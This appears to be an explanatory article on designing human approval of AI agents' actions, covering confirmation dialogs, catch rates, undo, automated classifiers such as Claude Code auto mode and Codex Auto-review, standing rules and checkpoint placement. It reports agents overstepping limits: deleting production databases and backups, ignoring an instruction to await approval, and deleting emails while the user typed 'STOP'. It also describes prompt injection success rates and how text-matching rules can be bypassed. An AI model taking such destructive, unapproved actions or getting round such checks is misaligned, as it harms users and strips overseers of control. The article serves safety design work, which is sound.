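# Human Review of Proposed Automated Changes: Interface Design and Confirmation Dialogs

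## What an approval step asks of a reviewer

In human review of automated changes, software proposes a change to a file, database, prescription or other record, and a person decides whether it takes effect. Hospitals, banks and software teams have used versions of this for years, and it has spread further with AI agents, which are AI systems that use software tools to carry out tasks. A proposed change that has not yet taken effect is a *pending change*. It waits for a yes or no at the *approval step*, and the person who answers is the *reviewer*. An approval step works if the reviewer notices a harmful change, understands it and refuses it, and a log entry showing that somebody pressed a button is weak evidence that the reviewer did any of these things.

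Suppose that a developer at a small online company asks an agent to remove the old test records from the customer table. Colleagues created these records over the years to try out the sign-up page, and each one carries a flag, `is_test`, that separates it from the record of a live customer. The agent looks through the table, finds that many of the oldest rows are test records, and proposes this command:

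`DELETE FROM customers WHERE created_at < '2025-01-01';`

The command would delete every row from before 2025, which covers 400 test records and 8,000 live customers who signed up before then. It is missing the condition `AND is_test = true`, which would exclude those customers. The agent has not run the command yet. A box on the screen shows the command's text, with buttons to approve or refuse it.

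A request like this, for approval of a single action, is a *permission prompt*. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that Claude Code, the company's coding agent, by default asked users before it ran commands or modified files. In August 2026, the company began moving that default to an automated check. Anthropic calls the error in the example an "honest mistake", in which the agent misjudges how far an action reaches, for instance by mistaking a shared resource for a test one.

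Real cases have been worse. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports that in April 2026 a coding agent misread a routine task and deleted the production database of PocketOS, a rental management platform, and all its backups. Alexey Grigorev's *How I Dropped Our Production Database* describes a closer parallel from that February. Grigorev, who runs an online course platform, wanted to delete only some duplicate resources that a botched deployment had just created. The agent proposed `terraform destroy`. Terraform is a tool for managing cloud infrastructure, and this command removes everything on the list of resources it keeps. The agent's stated reason was that Terraform had created the duplicates and so should remove them. "That looked logical," Grigorev writes. The command removed the live database, with two and a half years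 of student submissions, and the cloud provider needed about a day to restore it.

An approval step also has to be built into the software that executes the command, because an agent may not follow an instruction to ask first. Jason Lemkin, a technology entrepreneur, told an agent from the company Replit not to proceed without human approval. The agent still deleted a live database containing data on more than 1,200 executives, Fortune (2025) reported, citing Lemkin's posts.

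### Slips, mistakes and "Are you sure?"

The box in front of the developer looks much like an older device, the *confirmation dialog*, a message that blocks an action until the person confirms or cancels it. If the developer had typed the `DELETE` command by hand, the database program might have shown the question "Are you sure?" with the same two buttons. The developer could then have checked the command against what they meant it to do. A person reviewing an agent's command had a goal but didn't come up with the command, so they have to work out what it would do.

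In *The Design of Everyday Things*, Donald Norman divides human error into slips and mistakes, a classification he developed with the British psychologist James Reason. In a *slip*, the intention is right but the execution goes wrong. Norman's example is pouring milk into a cup of coffee and then putting the cup in the refrigerator. In a *mistake*, the goal or plan is itself wrong, even if the person carries it out flawlessly. One such mistake, calculating the weight of fuel in pounds instead of kilograms, contributed to a Boeing 767's emergency landing.

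Norman then tells two stories about closing a window on a computer. In the first, he means to type a capital W but presses the wrong modifier key, which gives the command to close the window. A dialog asks him to confirm. He was expecting a letter, so the question surprises him and he cancels. In the second, he decides to close some temporary notes he has finished with, without saving them, but a different window is active. The same dialog appears. He expected it this time, so he doesn't read it, and he loses work he wanted to keep. Norman considers the second case partly a slip, because he had lost track of which window was active, and partly a mistake, because he decided not to read the question.

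The dialog in the first story works because it surprises the user, which doesn't happen in the second. Norman argues that people who have just requested an operation are usually certain they want it, and attend more to the action than to the object it will affect. His evidence is two episodes from his own work, with no error counts, so it establishes a mechanism but not the size of its effect. The dialog may also catch fewer slips than the first story suggests, because repetition removes the surprise through habituation, the decline in a person's response to a repeated stimulus. The interface designer Aza Raskin, writing in A List Apart, observes that after enough repetitions people learn to close and click in one continuous gesture. UXmatters' *Designing with the Mind in Mind* (2020) treats an unthinking Yes to "close without saving?" as itself a slip, in which a well-practised sequence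 takes over from the intended one.

The agent's faulty `DELETE` is a mistake because the agent chose the wrong means to the right objective. *Learning from errors and failure in educational contexts*, following Reason, counts failures in choosing either the aim or the means as mistakes. A developer who approves the command makes the same mistake. They want to remove old test records, believe the command does that, and press the button they intended to press, so they can truthfully answer yes to "Are you sure?" The prompt doesn't surprise them either, because the agent asks before each command and they have learned to expect it.

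Watching more closely does not necessarily help either. Norman points out that once someone has settled on a wrong plan, the actions that follow are all consistent with it, and seeing them done correctly can make the observer more confident. For example, a tidy, valid SQL statement that arrives just after a request to delete records looks like competent work, even if the plan to delete them was wrong.

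### Notice, understand, compare, act

To refuse the bad command, the developer has to first notice that there is something to decide, then understand what the command would do, compare that with what they wanted, and act on the comparison.

A reviewer can see a dialog box without noticing what it says. In *Unnecessary Dialogs*, on Coding Horror, the programmer Jeff Atwood retells a story about a parent who opened a spreadsheet at a meeting, saw Excel's macro warning, and asked the room what it meant without reading any of it. In the database example, a developer fails at this step by pressing Enter to dismiss the box while busy in another window.

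At the second stage, a bystander more or less made the parent read the text, which told her that macros can be harmful. She still could not say what would happen if she opened this spreadsheet, and she asked whether it was all right to open it. Expertise only partly protects against this. Grigorev teaches Terraform and knew exactly what `terraform destroy` does, but he told an interviewer in Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?* that he had not noticed that the agent had unpacked an archive from his old computer and replaced the current list with the production system's. A command's effect depends on its text and on the state of the system it runs against, and a permission prompt often shows only the text. The developer with the `DELETE` command can read every word and still not know that 8,000 live customers match the date.

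Comparison fails when the reviewer knows the effect but remembers the request only vaguely. The developer may see that every row from before 2025 will be deleted and still approve, because they now remember "old test records" as "old records". Nobody can judge the command by itself at this stage, because the same line of SQL would be correct if the company had decided to purge every account from before 2025. Grigorev, by contrast, had set a clear standard earlier in the session: delete only the new resources, and show the list first. Neither of his accounts mentions a list accompanying the later proposal to run `terraform destroy`, so he had nothing to compare with that standard.

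The next stage is acting on the decision. A developer who has decided to refuse can still slip and press the wrong button, or refuse after the command has started. This is the only one of the four stages where an "Are you sure?" prompt helps much, because it gives a second chance to someone who has already judged correctly.

These failures are all logged as "approved", but they need different fixes. A more conspicuous prompt doesn't help a developer who read the command and misunderstood it. A reviewer who can't tell what a correct command does may also refuse it to be safe, stopping the work unnecessarily.

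### Approval before action and the right of veto

In the database example, nothing happens until the developer answers. The company could instead give the developer a veto by having the agent announce the command and run it after thirty seconds unless the developer objects. Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 report on remotely operated underwater vehicles, *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, includes both arrangements in its ten-step scale of automation. At the fifth step, the computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves. At the sixth, it informs the person of the selected action in time to stop it. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, doubt that such levels predict human performance well enough to guide design, so the scale is safer to use for describing designs than for choosing them.

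An approval step and a veto differ in what happens when the reviewer doesn't respond. If the developer has gone to lunch, an approval step leaves the customer table intact and the task unfinished, while a veto step lets the deletion go ahead. A veto also limits the time available for all four stages. The PocketOS agent deleted the database and its backups in nine seconds. Someone watching it would have had those nine seconds to notice, understand, compare and act, with less data left to save as time passed.

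Grigorev had something closer to a veto than to an approval step. He told Rootly that he had been running the agent in a mode that skips permission prompts. Earlier that evening, the agent had reported that it would create about a hundred resources, where he expected five or six, and it began creating them while he was still taking in the number. He stopped it after some had been created. He says of the later command that he "saw it and didn't stop it".

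Requiring approval, however, protects mainly against an absent reviewer. A reviewer who is present but misunderstands the change will let it through whether the system requires approval or only allows a veto. In *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, a paper for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), Sharkey (2018) distinguishes between programs that select a target a human must approve before an attack and programs that give a human a limited time to veto the attack. Sharkey rejects the veto because a short window leaves no room for doubt. He also rejects approval because of automation bias, a tendency to trust a computer's answer and not look for evidence against it, and cites an experiment by Cummings on an interface for supervising Tomahawk missiles in flight. When the computer's recommendation was wrong, operators who approved recommendations were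 significantly less accurate. Choosing targets is very different from cleaning up a database, but the reviewer is in a similar position, with one finished proposal on the screen and a button to accept it.

### Catch rate and wrong refusal rate

Checking whether reviewers do more than press buttons requires sorting their decisions by what each change would have done. A harmful change here is one the reviewer would refuse if they fully understood its effect. There are four possible outcomes, since a reviewer can approve or refuse a change that is either harmful or harmless.

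| | Reviewer refuses | Reviewer approves |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmful change** | Caught | Missed |
| **Harmless change** | Wrongly refused | Rightly approved |

The *catch rate* is the share of harmful pending changes that reviewers refuse. The *wrong refusal rate* is the share of harmless pending changes that they refuse. Anthropic's engineers evaluate their automated check in the same way, by the share of dangerous actions it lets through (100% minus the catch rate) and the share of benign actions it blocks (the wrong refusal rate).

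To catch a harmful change, a reviewer must succeed at all four stages. If they succeed at each stage 90% of the time, given that they succeeded at the one before, they catch about 66% of harmful changes (0.9⁴).

Most logs record approvals but neither rate, and the approval rate provides very little information when harmful changes are rare. Suppose four reviewers each judge 1,000 proposals, of which 10 are harmful.

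| Reviewer | Harmful refused (of 10) | Harmless refused (of 990) | Approval rate | Catch rate | Wrong refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 10 | 0 | 99.0% | 100% | 0% |
| Careful | 9 | 10 | 98.1% | 90% | 1.0% |
| Refuses at random | 0 | 19 | 98.1% | 0% | 1.9% |
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The careful reviewer and the one who refuses at random have the same approval rate. (Nineteen random refusals would miss all ten harmful changes about four times in five.) The general relation shows why. If *h* is the share of proposals that are harmful, *c* the catch rate and *w* the wrong refusal rate, then

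approval rate = 1 − [*h* × *c* + (1 − *h*) × *w*].

When *h* is 1%, going from catching no harmful changes to catching all of them lowers the approval rate by only one percentage point. A small change in *w* can hide that difference completely. Because harmful changes are so rare, a careful reviewer with a wrong refusal rate of 5% would turn down about 50 harmless changes to stop 9 harmful ones.

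Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code. The company takes this as a sign that many users click by reflex, though it grants that most prompts are probably for safe commands. If fewer than 3% of prompts are harmful, the approval rate could be 97% whether users catch none of the harmful ones or all of them. The same users reject 39% of the agent's plans, so they do refuse things, but a person can reject a plan simply because they would like a different one.

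Anthropic had a research vendor replace one permission prompt with a prompt for a clearly dangerous command in the sessions of 1,053 paid testers, and 143 of them (13.6%) refused it. The testers were working in an environment set up for the study, with none of their own code at stake, so developers protecting their own databases may be more careful.

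## Choosing which changes should wait for a person

A prompt takes the reviewer's time, and a long run of prompts for harmless changes makes them less likely to read the one that matters. A designer therefore has to decide which changes need a person. Software has four other ways to handle a change. It can make the change and keep a way to undo it, refuse the change, or send it to an automated check, which for agents is often a second AI model that approves or blocks it. It can also apply a *standing rule*, a decision someone made in advance to allow, refuse or ask about a class of actions, such as "always allow the test suite".

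### Sorting changes by what could go wrong

The choice depends mostly on whether anyone can reverse the change, whether it affects people who didn't ask for it, how much harm it could do, and what it costs to wait. A rough calculation shows how these trade off. In money terms, asking a person pays off when

*h* × *c* × *L* > *d* + (1 − *h*) × *w* × *r*.

The left side is the average loss that each prompt prevents, which is the share of proposals that are harmful (*h*) times the catch rate (*c*) times the loss if a harmful change goes through (*L*). The right side is the average cost of asking, which is the cost of the interruption and delay (*d*) plus the cost of refusing a harmless change (*r*), weighted by how often that happens (*w* is the wrong refusal rate). Suppose that 1% of proposals are harmful, that reviewers catch half of them and wrongly refuse 1% of harmless ones, and that an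 interruption costs $5 and a wrong refusal $20. Asking is then worthwhile if a harmful change would cost more than about $1,040. Deleting 8,000 live customer records would easily exceed that, but a bad edit that takes a minute to restore would not. If reviewers catch only one harmful change in ten, the threshold rises to about $5,200.

Companies count their own losses more readily than those of a customer whose account disappears, so effects on other people deserve separate attention. Six actions that an agent might propose come out like this:

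| Proposed action | Reversible? | Who else it affects | Possible harm | Cost of waiting | Route |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit a source file that has a saved version history | Yes, in seconds | Nobody yet | Small | High, because edits are constant | Run, with undo |
| Run the project's own tests | Nothing to reverse | Nobody | Very small | High | Standing rule to allow |
| Install a software package that the project doesn't list | Partly | Possibly customers | Usually none, occasionally large | Moderate | Automated check |
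| Send the company's passwords to an unknown website | No | Customers and staff | Very large | None | Refuse |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | No, once people have read it | The user's household | Moderate | Low | Wait for a person |
| Delete every customer row from before 2025 | Only from a backup | 8,000 customers | Very large | Low | Wait for a person |

Installing a package that isn't on the approved list is the hardest case to decide. Most installations are harmless and there are too many for a person to study, but a malicious package can run its own code as it installs. Sending passwords to an unknown recipient is an easier case. Hardly any legitimate task involves it, so the system should block it without asking, because a prompt would mainly give a tired reviewer the chance to approve it.

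### Undo instead of "Are you sure?"

Designers argued for undo long before AI agents existed. Salon (2000) reported the interface designer Jef Raskin's warning that people get so used to confirmation messages that they ignore even one saying that formatting a disk will erase it. According to Salon, a general undo facility would be far better. David Platt goes further in *To Confirm is Useless, to Undo Divine*, writing that confirmation shouldn't exist anywhere and that he has never seen anyone click No. His position is too strong, since a dialog did catch Norman's mistyped W.

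Raskin's son Aza makes the fuller case for undo over warnings in A List Apart's *Never Use a Warning When you Mean Undo*. People often realise their error a split second after making it, which is too late for a confirmation dialog but in time for an undo link. In his example, Gmail deletes a message at once and shows a link to restore it, so users don't have to confirm deletions they intended. If they miss the link, the message is still in the trash. He supports this with examples rather than measurements, but the reasoning fits what happens with slips.

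Undo works less well for mistaken decisions than for misclicks. Someone who clicks the wrong row sees it vanish, and one reader of Raskin's article claimed that people almost always notice within a second or two. A developer who approves the faulty `DELETE` sees exactly what they expected. They may discover the error a week later from a customer who can't log in, long after a ten-second undo link has disappeared. Undo for an agent's work has to remain available for as long as people take to discover the damage.

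Another reader described a simple way to build one, using a database column called `is_deleted`. The agent's command would mark the 8,400 rows and leave them in place, and the company could erase marked rows a month later. The missing condition would then do far less damage, though live customers would still be locked out until somebody noticed, and the company would lose any orders they might have placed. The saved copy also has to be somewhere the agent can't reach, unlike the backups at PocketOS.

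Undo gets harder when several people work on the same thing. A third reader, who had accidentally deleted a colleague's text in a shared editor, asked what undo should do if somebody had since typed in the same place. Once a message or payment has left the system, undoing it depends on other people. The recipient may have read the message, and a refund needs the payee's cooperation. Software can add a veto period by holding a message for a few seconds, but this helps only a sender who notices the error in that time.

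### An automated check: Claude Code's auto mode

Auto mode in Claude Code applies up to three filters to an action. The user's own rules come first. According to Anthropic's documentation, a matching rule usually settles the action immediately by allowing it, refusing it or prompting the user. The software then allows actions that only read, along with most edits to files in the project folder. The remaining actions include most shell commands and requests to outside websites. With a few exceptions, these go to the *classifier*, a separate model that decides whether to block them.

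The classifier receives the user's messages, the agent's actions and a file of project instructions. Anthropic withholds the agent's own explanations so that they can't persuade the classifier to approve something. It also withholds the output of the agent's commands, because a web page or file may contain planted instructions (*prompt injection*). Without that output, the classifier would have to judge the `DELETE` command from its text and the request about old test records, with no query result showing how many live customers match the date. A developer reading a bare permission prompt lacks much the same information.

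The classifier might still block the command, because it is instructed to treat anything the agent chose for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. In Anthropic's example, a user asked an agent to "cancel my job", and the agent searched the cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. Auto mode blocks this because the job could have been somebody else's. Users can lift many blocks by naming the action and the detail that makes it dangerous. For a force push, which overwrites the shared history of a project's code, they have to name the branch as well as saying "you can force-push".

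Each action that reaches the classifier gets a fast yes-or-no pass that leans towards blocking. If that pass flags the action, a slower one reasons about the same material and may release it. In Anthropic's test of an early version, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, the fast pass alone blocked 8.5% of 10,000 ordinary actions from employees' sessions, and the two passes together blocked 0.4%. The slower pass also released some dangerous actions. The full system missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that the engineers examined, the classifier identified the danger but failed at the stage of comparing the action with the request, because it read too much into the user's words. For instance, it took a request to clean up a proposed code change as permission to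 force-push.

In auto mode, some actions are subject to a *hard block*, which the user can't override. Anthropic designed the classifier never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside party, and organisations can add their own categories of blocked actions. A user who still wants to take such an action has to leave auto mode or run the command by hand. Trading and hospital ordering systems also have hard blocks.

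When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives a reason and usually looks for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code pauses auto mode and goes back to prompting the user. Auto mode resumes when the user approves the prompted action. Even in auto mode, Claude Code prompts the user for any action that matches an "ask" rule they have set.

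#### The comparison with manual approval

Anthropic compared manual approval with auto mode in Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026. Its safety systems had flagged all of these sessions for review, and the account owners had agreed to the use of their data. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harm counted as serious if it was at least as bad as deleting rows from a production database. Anthropic reports serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

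These users were not randomly assigned to a mode, and developers who keep manual approval may be the ones who work on live systems, where a wrong command does more damage. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so they depend on how many harmless sessions the safety systems flag. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, 63 of them seriously harmful, and the safety systems flagged all 63 in each group. If they flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions in total, the percentages would be 6.3% for manual and 2.4% for auto mode, even though the two modes were equally safe. Anthropic's announcement gives the percentages without the number of sessions behind them. Manual sessions may also contain commands that no person reviewed, because many users have rules that let whole classes of commands through.

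The experiment with 1,053 testers avoids these problems because the classifier judged the same dangerous commands as the testers. It blocked 89% of them. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, and its engineers concede that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who checks every action carefully. The company with the customer table could sensibly leave the agent's routine commands to the classifier and send any command that deletes live customer data to the developer.

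### A second design: Codex Auto-review

The first safeguard in OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, is a *sandbox*, a restricted environment. In the default mode, the agent can read files, edit a chosen folder and run local commands inside the sandbox without approval. It must request approval to go further, for example to reach the internet. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes an option that sends these requests to a second agent instead of the user.

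The sandbox removes most of the prompts. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, of which 9,280 stayed within the sandbox. The other 720 would each have interrupted a user under manual approval. The reviewing agent approved 713 of them and refused 7. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

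Unlike Anthropic's classifier, this reviewing agent receives the output of earlier commands, and it can run its own read-only checks, though it rarely does. In the customer table example, it might learn from an earlier query that 8,400 rows match the date. But planted text can reach it too. In OpenAI's tests on synthetic cases, it refused 90.3% of overeager actions and 99.3% of the main types of prompt injection, but human and automated attackers found ways to mislead it. It also reviews only requests to cross the boundary. If the developer had already given the sandbox access to the production database, the `DELETE` would run without any review.

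Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test both products in July 2026 by running 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% of the time with Auto-review, so the restrictions and the reviewing agent together stopped about two thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with no check running, so the test provides little evidence of what auto mode adds.

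Whether a model should make these decisions at all is disputed. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, argue that human participation is indispensable because requests are often too vague for any model to work out what the user would accept, and because an attacker who can fool the agent may be able to fool the model that checks it. They also cite the 21 agent products they examined as of April 2026. Of these, 15 asked for approval while the agent ran, 16 let users limit what it could reach, and none used a model to check actions against the user's intent. That last count is out of date, because OpenAI released Auto-review the same month and Anthropic has since made auto mode a default. The point about vague requests has stronger support, since misjudged consent explains most of the classifier misses that Anthropic's engineers examined.

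Users may not know which kind of review they are getting. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) surveyed 21 proposed permission systems and tried out five commercial agents. The commercial agents tended either to prompt constantly or to review actions automatically, with little that users could see or control. When the researchers set a tool in the Claude chatbot to "Needs approval", the agent still created an email draft without asking them. The only other settings were to always allow the tool or to block it.

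### Standing rules and the appeal of "ask"

A standing rule lets the user decide at a quieter moment, before the agent starts work. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested whether such rules protect people better. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and errands. The agent proposed 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11, and the other seven were overreach, such as reading bank transactions to help with a trip budget or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

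One group approved or denied every action. For a second group, a model allowed some actions and passed the rest to the participant. The third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. Actions outside these categories ran automatically.

| Design | Overreach blocked | Overreach approved when the participant was asked | Average prompts |
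|---|---|---|---|
| Approve each action | 59.6% | 40.3% | 18.0 |
| Automated review | 53.9% | 46.1% | 10.0 |
| Standing rules | 39.6% | 66.8% | 10.9 |

After statistical adjustment, the group with standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than the group that approved each action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). It also blocked 14.5 points less than automated review, but this difference was no longer reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. The rules reduced the number of prompts but did not reliably save time once setup time was included.

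The main reason is that participants set 114 of the 140 rules to "ask", which postponed the decision. Of the 148 overreach actions that went through in this group, participants had approved 133 when prompted, and the other 15 ran under an "allow" rule. For private information, "never" would have blocked two overreach actions and nothing the tasks required, yet 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask". That choice was reasonable because they couldn't know this in advance, but it didn't protect them when the prompt came.

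It is unclear why this group approved more when asked. They may have assumed that their rules had already screened out the worst actions, but Yan did not collect reasons. The comparison is also uneven, because these participants saw prompts only for categories they had set to "ask". And an action outside the task isn't necessarily harmful, since some participants may have been glad to get the lounge pass. But in 56 cases, participants were asked to approve an action that they had said, before the task, the agent should never take, and they approved it in 24.

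The study used a scripted day with no real money at stake. Yan later recruited extra people for the standing-rules group only, and the gap was slightly larger, at 25.0 points, among the participants recruited before that.

The results from the automated review group suggest a different remedy, which is to refuse some actions without asking a person. The model flagged all seven overreach actions for the participants to review, along with three that the tasks required, and the participants approved 46% of the overreach. If the software had refused everything the model flagged, it would have stopped all the overreach but also blocked three of the 11 required actions. For a category of actions where wrong refusals do little harm, refusing is better than asking someone who will probably say yes.

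Software developers tend to err in the other direction, with rules that allow too much. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule to allow some shell commands. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow any command that starts with an interpreter such as `python`. The second rule is nearly as permissive as the first, because a Python script can do something as destructive as deleting a database. Anthropic doesn't make clear whether the two percentages refer to all active users or only to those who wrote rules, but even in the latter case, nearly a quarter of all active users have one of these two rules. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission prompts switched off. Trębacz and colleagues found the same `python` rule among a sizable minority of Codex users inside OpenAI.

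Auto mode ignores rules this broad so that they can't let commands bypass the classifier. A useful standing rule is narrow enough for its author to picture everything it covers. A rule allowing `npm test`, which runs a project's tests, meets that standard if the user trusts the test script. Yan suggests that software could propose narrow rules based on a user's past decisions. For example, after a user approves several messages to the same colleague, the software might offer to allow future messages to that colleague but keep asking about new recipients.

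### Enforcing "ask" outside the model

An instruction to ask before acting doesn't protect the user if it can drop out of the agent's memory. In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, told the open-source agent OpenClaw to look through her email and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked on a test inbox for weeks, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*, but on her real inbox the agent began deleting messages in bulk. Screenshots that Willison (2026) describes show her typing "Do not do that", then "Stop don't do anything", then "STOP OPENCLAW", while the agent carried on. She had to run to the computer to stop it.

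According to Yue, the real inbox was so large that it triggered *compaction*, in which the software condenses the earlier conversation to fit the model's text limit. The condensed version left out her instruction. That sentence in the conversation had been the only restraint on the agent, since nothing in the mail software required her approval.

An enforced rule is stored in the program that carries out the agent's actions. When the agent calls the tool that deletes mail, the program looks up the rule, finds "ask" and holds the call until a person answers. Compaction doesn't affect the rule, because the rule is stored outside the conversation. If the agent loses the instruction and tries to delete a message, the person still gets a prompt.

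Auto mode has both kinds of boundary. If a user writes "wait until I review before deploying", the classifier treats that as a reason to block a deployment. But it rereads the conversation each time, so compaction can also remove this boundary. Anthropic advises users who need a firm guarantee to add a deny rule, which the software applies in every mode, including the one that skips prompts. Wang and colleagues point out that instruction files an agent reads at the start of a session don't provide this guarantee, because they depend on the model following them.

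Enforcement also depends on recognising which actions a rule covers. Yan built a program that sits between an agent and its tools and uses a model to sort the tools by consequence, such as deleting or spending. In a test with simulated "never" rules, it failed to stop 14% of the tools in the forbidden category. Claude Code's rules match the text of a command, so a script that does the same thing under another name can get past them. For the customer table, the company can avoid both problems by setting the limit in the database. The agent's account could read the rows but not delete them, and a second account, which the agent cannot use, would run a deletion only after the developer had approved it.

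## Choosing when to ask: each action, the plan, a checkpoint or the end

A company that wants a person to approve deletions from its customer table still has to choose when to ask. Suppose an agent cleans up the table in four steps: it finds the old test records, saves a copy of them, deletes them, and updates a sign-up report that the sales team uses. The developer could approve each action as it comes up, approve a plan before the first step, check the work at one or two points along the way, or review only the finished result.

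| When the developer looks | What they can see | What the faulty `DELETE` has cost by then |
|---|---|---|
| Before each action | The exact command, one step at a time | Nothing |
| Once, on the plan | The whole approach, in general terms | Nothing, but the agent may not have written the command yet |
| At a checkpoint after step 3 | The effect of the first three steps | 8,000 live customers, unless a backup exists |
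| At the end | The finished table and report | The same customers, plus a wrong report that the sales team may already have used |

Approving the plan lets the developer reject a bad approach before the agent has done any work. For example, they might notice that the agent intends to pick out test records by date when the table has a flag for them. But the plan may contain only the line "delete the old test records", which matches what the developer wants without showing how the agent will choose the records. Approving each action shows the developer the command itself. It also produces the most prompts, and the testers in Anthropic's experiment caught fewer dangerous commands as a session went on.

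At a checkpoint or at the end, the developer can see real results, and 8,400 missing rows are easier to notice than a missing condition. But by then the rows are gone, unless the agent was working on a copy. Programmers often have the agent edit a separate copy of the code and submit the finished work as a *pull request*, a set of proposed changes that takes effect only when somebody accepts it. According to Anthropic, research agents at Nuro, a self-driving vehicle company, work overnight and leave finished pull requests for engineers to review in the morning. With a pull request, the review at the end is a true approval step, although one early error can mean redoing the whole night's work.

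### Placing checkpoints to save time

Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, worked out where to put checkpoints to finish a long task correctly in the least time. They first watched eight people supervise commercial agents on jobs such as planning a trip and turning invoices into a spreadsheet. Seven disliked checking only at the end, but one said they would rather do a task themselves than check every step.

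When an agent made an error, most participants went through the same cycle. They *confirmed* the result by comparing the final screen with what they had asked for. If it was wrong, they *diagnosed* the problem by checking the agent's steps from the beginning until they found the first bad one. They *corrected* that step by telling the agent what to do instead, then waited while the agent *redid* it and everything after it.

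The model adds up the expected time for this cycle. Suppose the reviewer has verified everything up to step *i* and will next check after step *j*. If each kind of work takes the same time at every step, the expected time to finish the task is

*T*(*i*, *j*) = *confirm* + P(no error) × *B*(*j*) + Σ P(first error at *m*) × [(*m* − *i*) × *diagnose* + *correct* + (*j* − *m* + 1) × *redo* + *B*(*m* − 1)].

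Here *B*(*j*) is the expected time to finish from a verified step *j*, with all later checks in the best places. The first term is the time for the check. The second covers the case where every step up to *j* is right and the agent carries on. The sum covers each step *m* from *i* + 1 to *j* where the first error could be. In each case the reviewer inspects the steps up to *m* and corrects *m*, the agent redoes the work from *m* to *j*, and the task continues from the last good step. The chance of no error is the product of the steps' reliabilities.

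Each value of *B* depends on what happens later in the task, so the software works backwards from the end. The task always ends with a check, so with one step left there is only one option. The software uses that result to compare the options with two steps left, then three, and so on. For each starting point, it keeps the next check that gives the lowest expected time. It can ignore correction time because somebody has to correct every error wherever the checks fall.

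#### The last two steps by hand

Zhou and colleagues illustrate the method with a five-step task in which steps 4 and 5 are each 85% reliable and confirming, diagnosing and redoing each take one unit of time. With only step 5 left, the reviewer spends one unit checking it. There is a 15% chance that it is wrong, which adds one unit to diagnose it and one to redo it. The reviewer is then back in the same position, because the second attempt can fail too:

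*B*(4) = 1 + 0.15 × (2 + *B*(4)), so *B*(4) ≈ 1.53.

With two steps left, the reviewer could check once at the end. If step 4 is wrong (15%), they inspect one step, the agent redoes two, and both steps remain to be verified. If only step 5 is wrong (0.85 × 0.15, or 12.75%), they inspect two steps, the agent redoes one, and one step remains:

*T*(3, 5) = 1 + 0.15 × (3 + *T*(3, 5)) + 0.1275 × (3 + 1.53), so *T*(3, 5) ≈ 2.39.

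Or the reviewer could stop the agent after step 4. If that step is right, one step remains. If it is wrong, they inspect it, the agent redoes it, and they continue by the cheaper route, which is the single check at the end:

*T*(3, 4) = 1 + 0.85 × 1.53 + 0.15 × (2 + 2.39) ≈ 2.96.

Checking once at the end is therefore quicker, by 0.57 units on average. The extra stop adds one check whenever step 4 is right, an average of 0.85 units. It saves redoing step 5 when step 4 was wrong (0.15 units) and inspecting step 4 a second time when only step 5 was wrong (about 0.13 units).

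The result reverses when steps are less reliable. At 50% reliability, the extra stop adds 0.50 units but saves 0.75, so the total is 8.00 units with the early stop and 8.25 without it. With these figures, the two options are equal when each step is about 62% reliable.

In a longer task, an early error spoils more of the later work, so checking is worth the time even when individual steps are more reliable. Zhou and colleagues applied the model to a 16-step image-editing task in which a check takes 10 seconds, inspecting a step takes 3 seconds and redoing one takes 10. When the steps are 70% reliable or worse, the model places a check after nearly every step. At 99%, it places a single check at the end. If a few steps in the middle are less reliable, it places more of the checks there.

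#### The test with 48 people

Zhou and colleagues then had 48 people supervise a simulated agent that shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. Each person did each kind of task twice, once with the model's checkpoints and once with a single check at the end. Checkpoints cut the average time from 264.70 to 228.86 seconds, or 13.54%, and 39 of the 48 participants (81%) preferred them. Checkpoints saved about 29% of the time when the error came early in the task and about 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late.

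The saving would probably be smaller in ordinary use, because six of each participant's seven trials contained an error, and a checkpoint only adds time when there is no error to find. The researchers also matched the agent's reliability to benchmarks on which agents finished only about 30% of tasks correctly, and agents have improved since. The exact placement of checkpoints may not matter much. In a simulation of the same three tasks, random checkpoints at the best frequency were almost as fast as the model's. A designer whose agent is about equally reliable at every step could therefore choose a sensible number of checkpoints without calculating where to put them.

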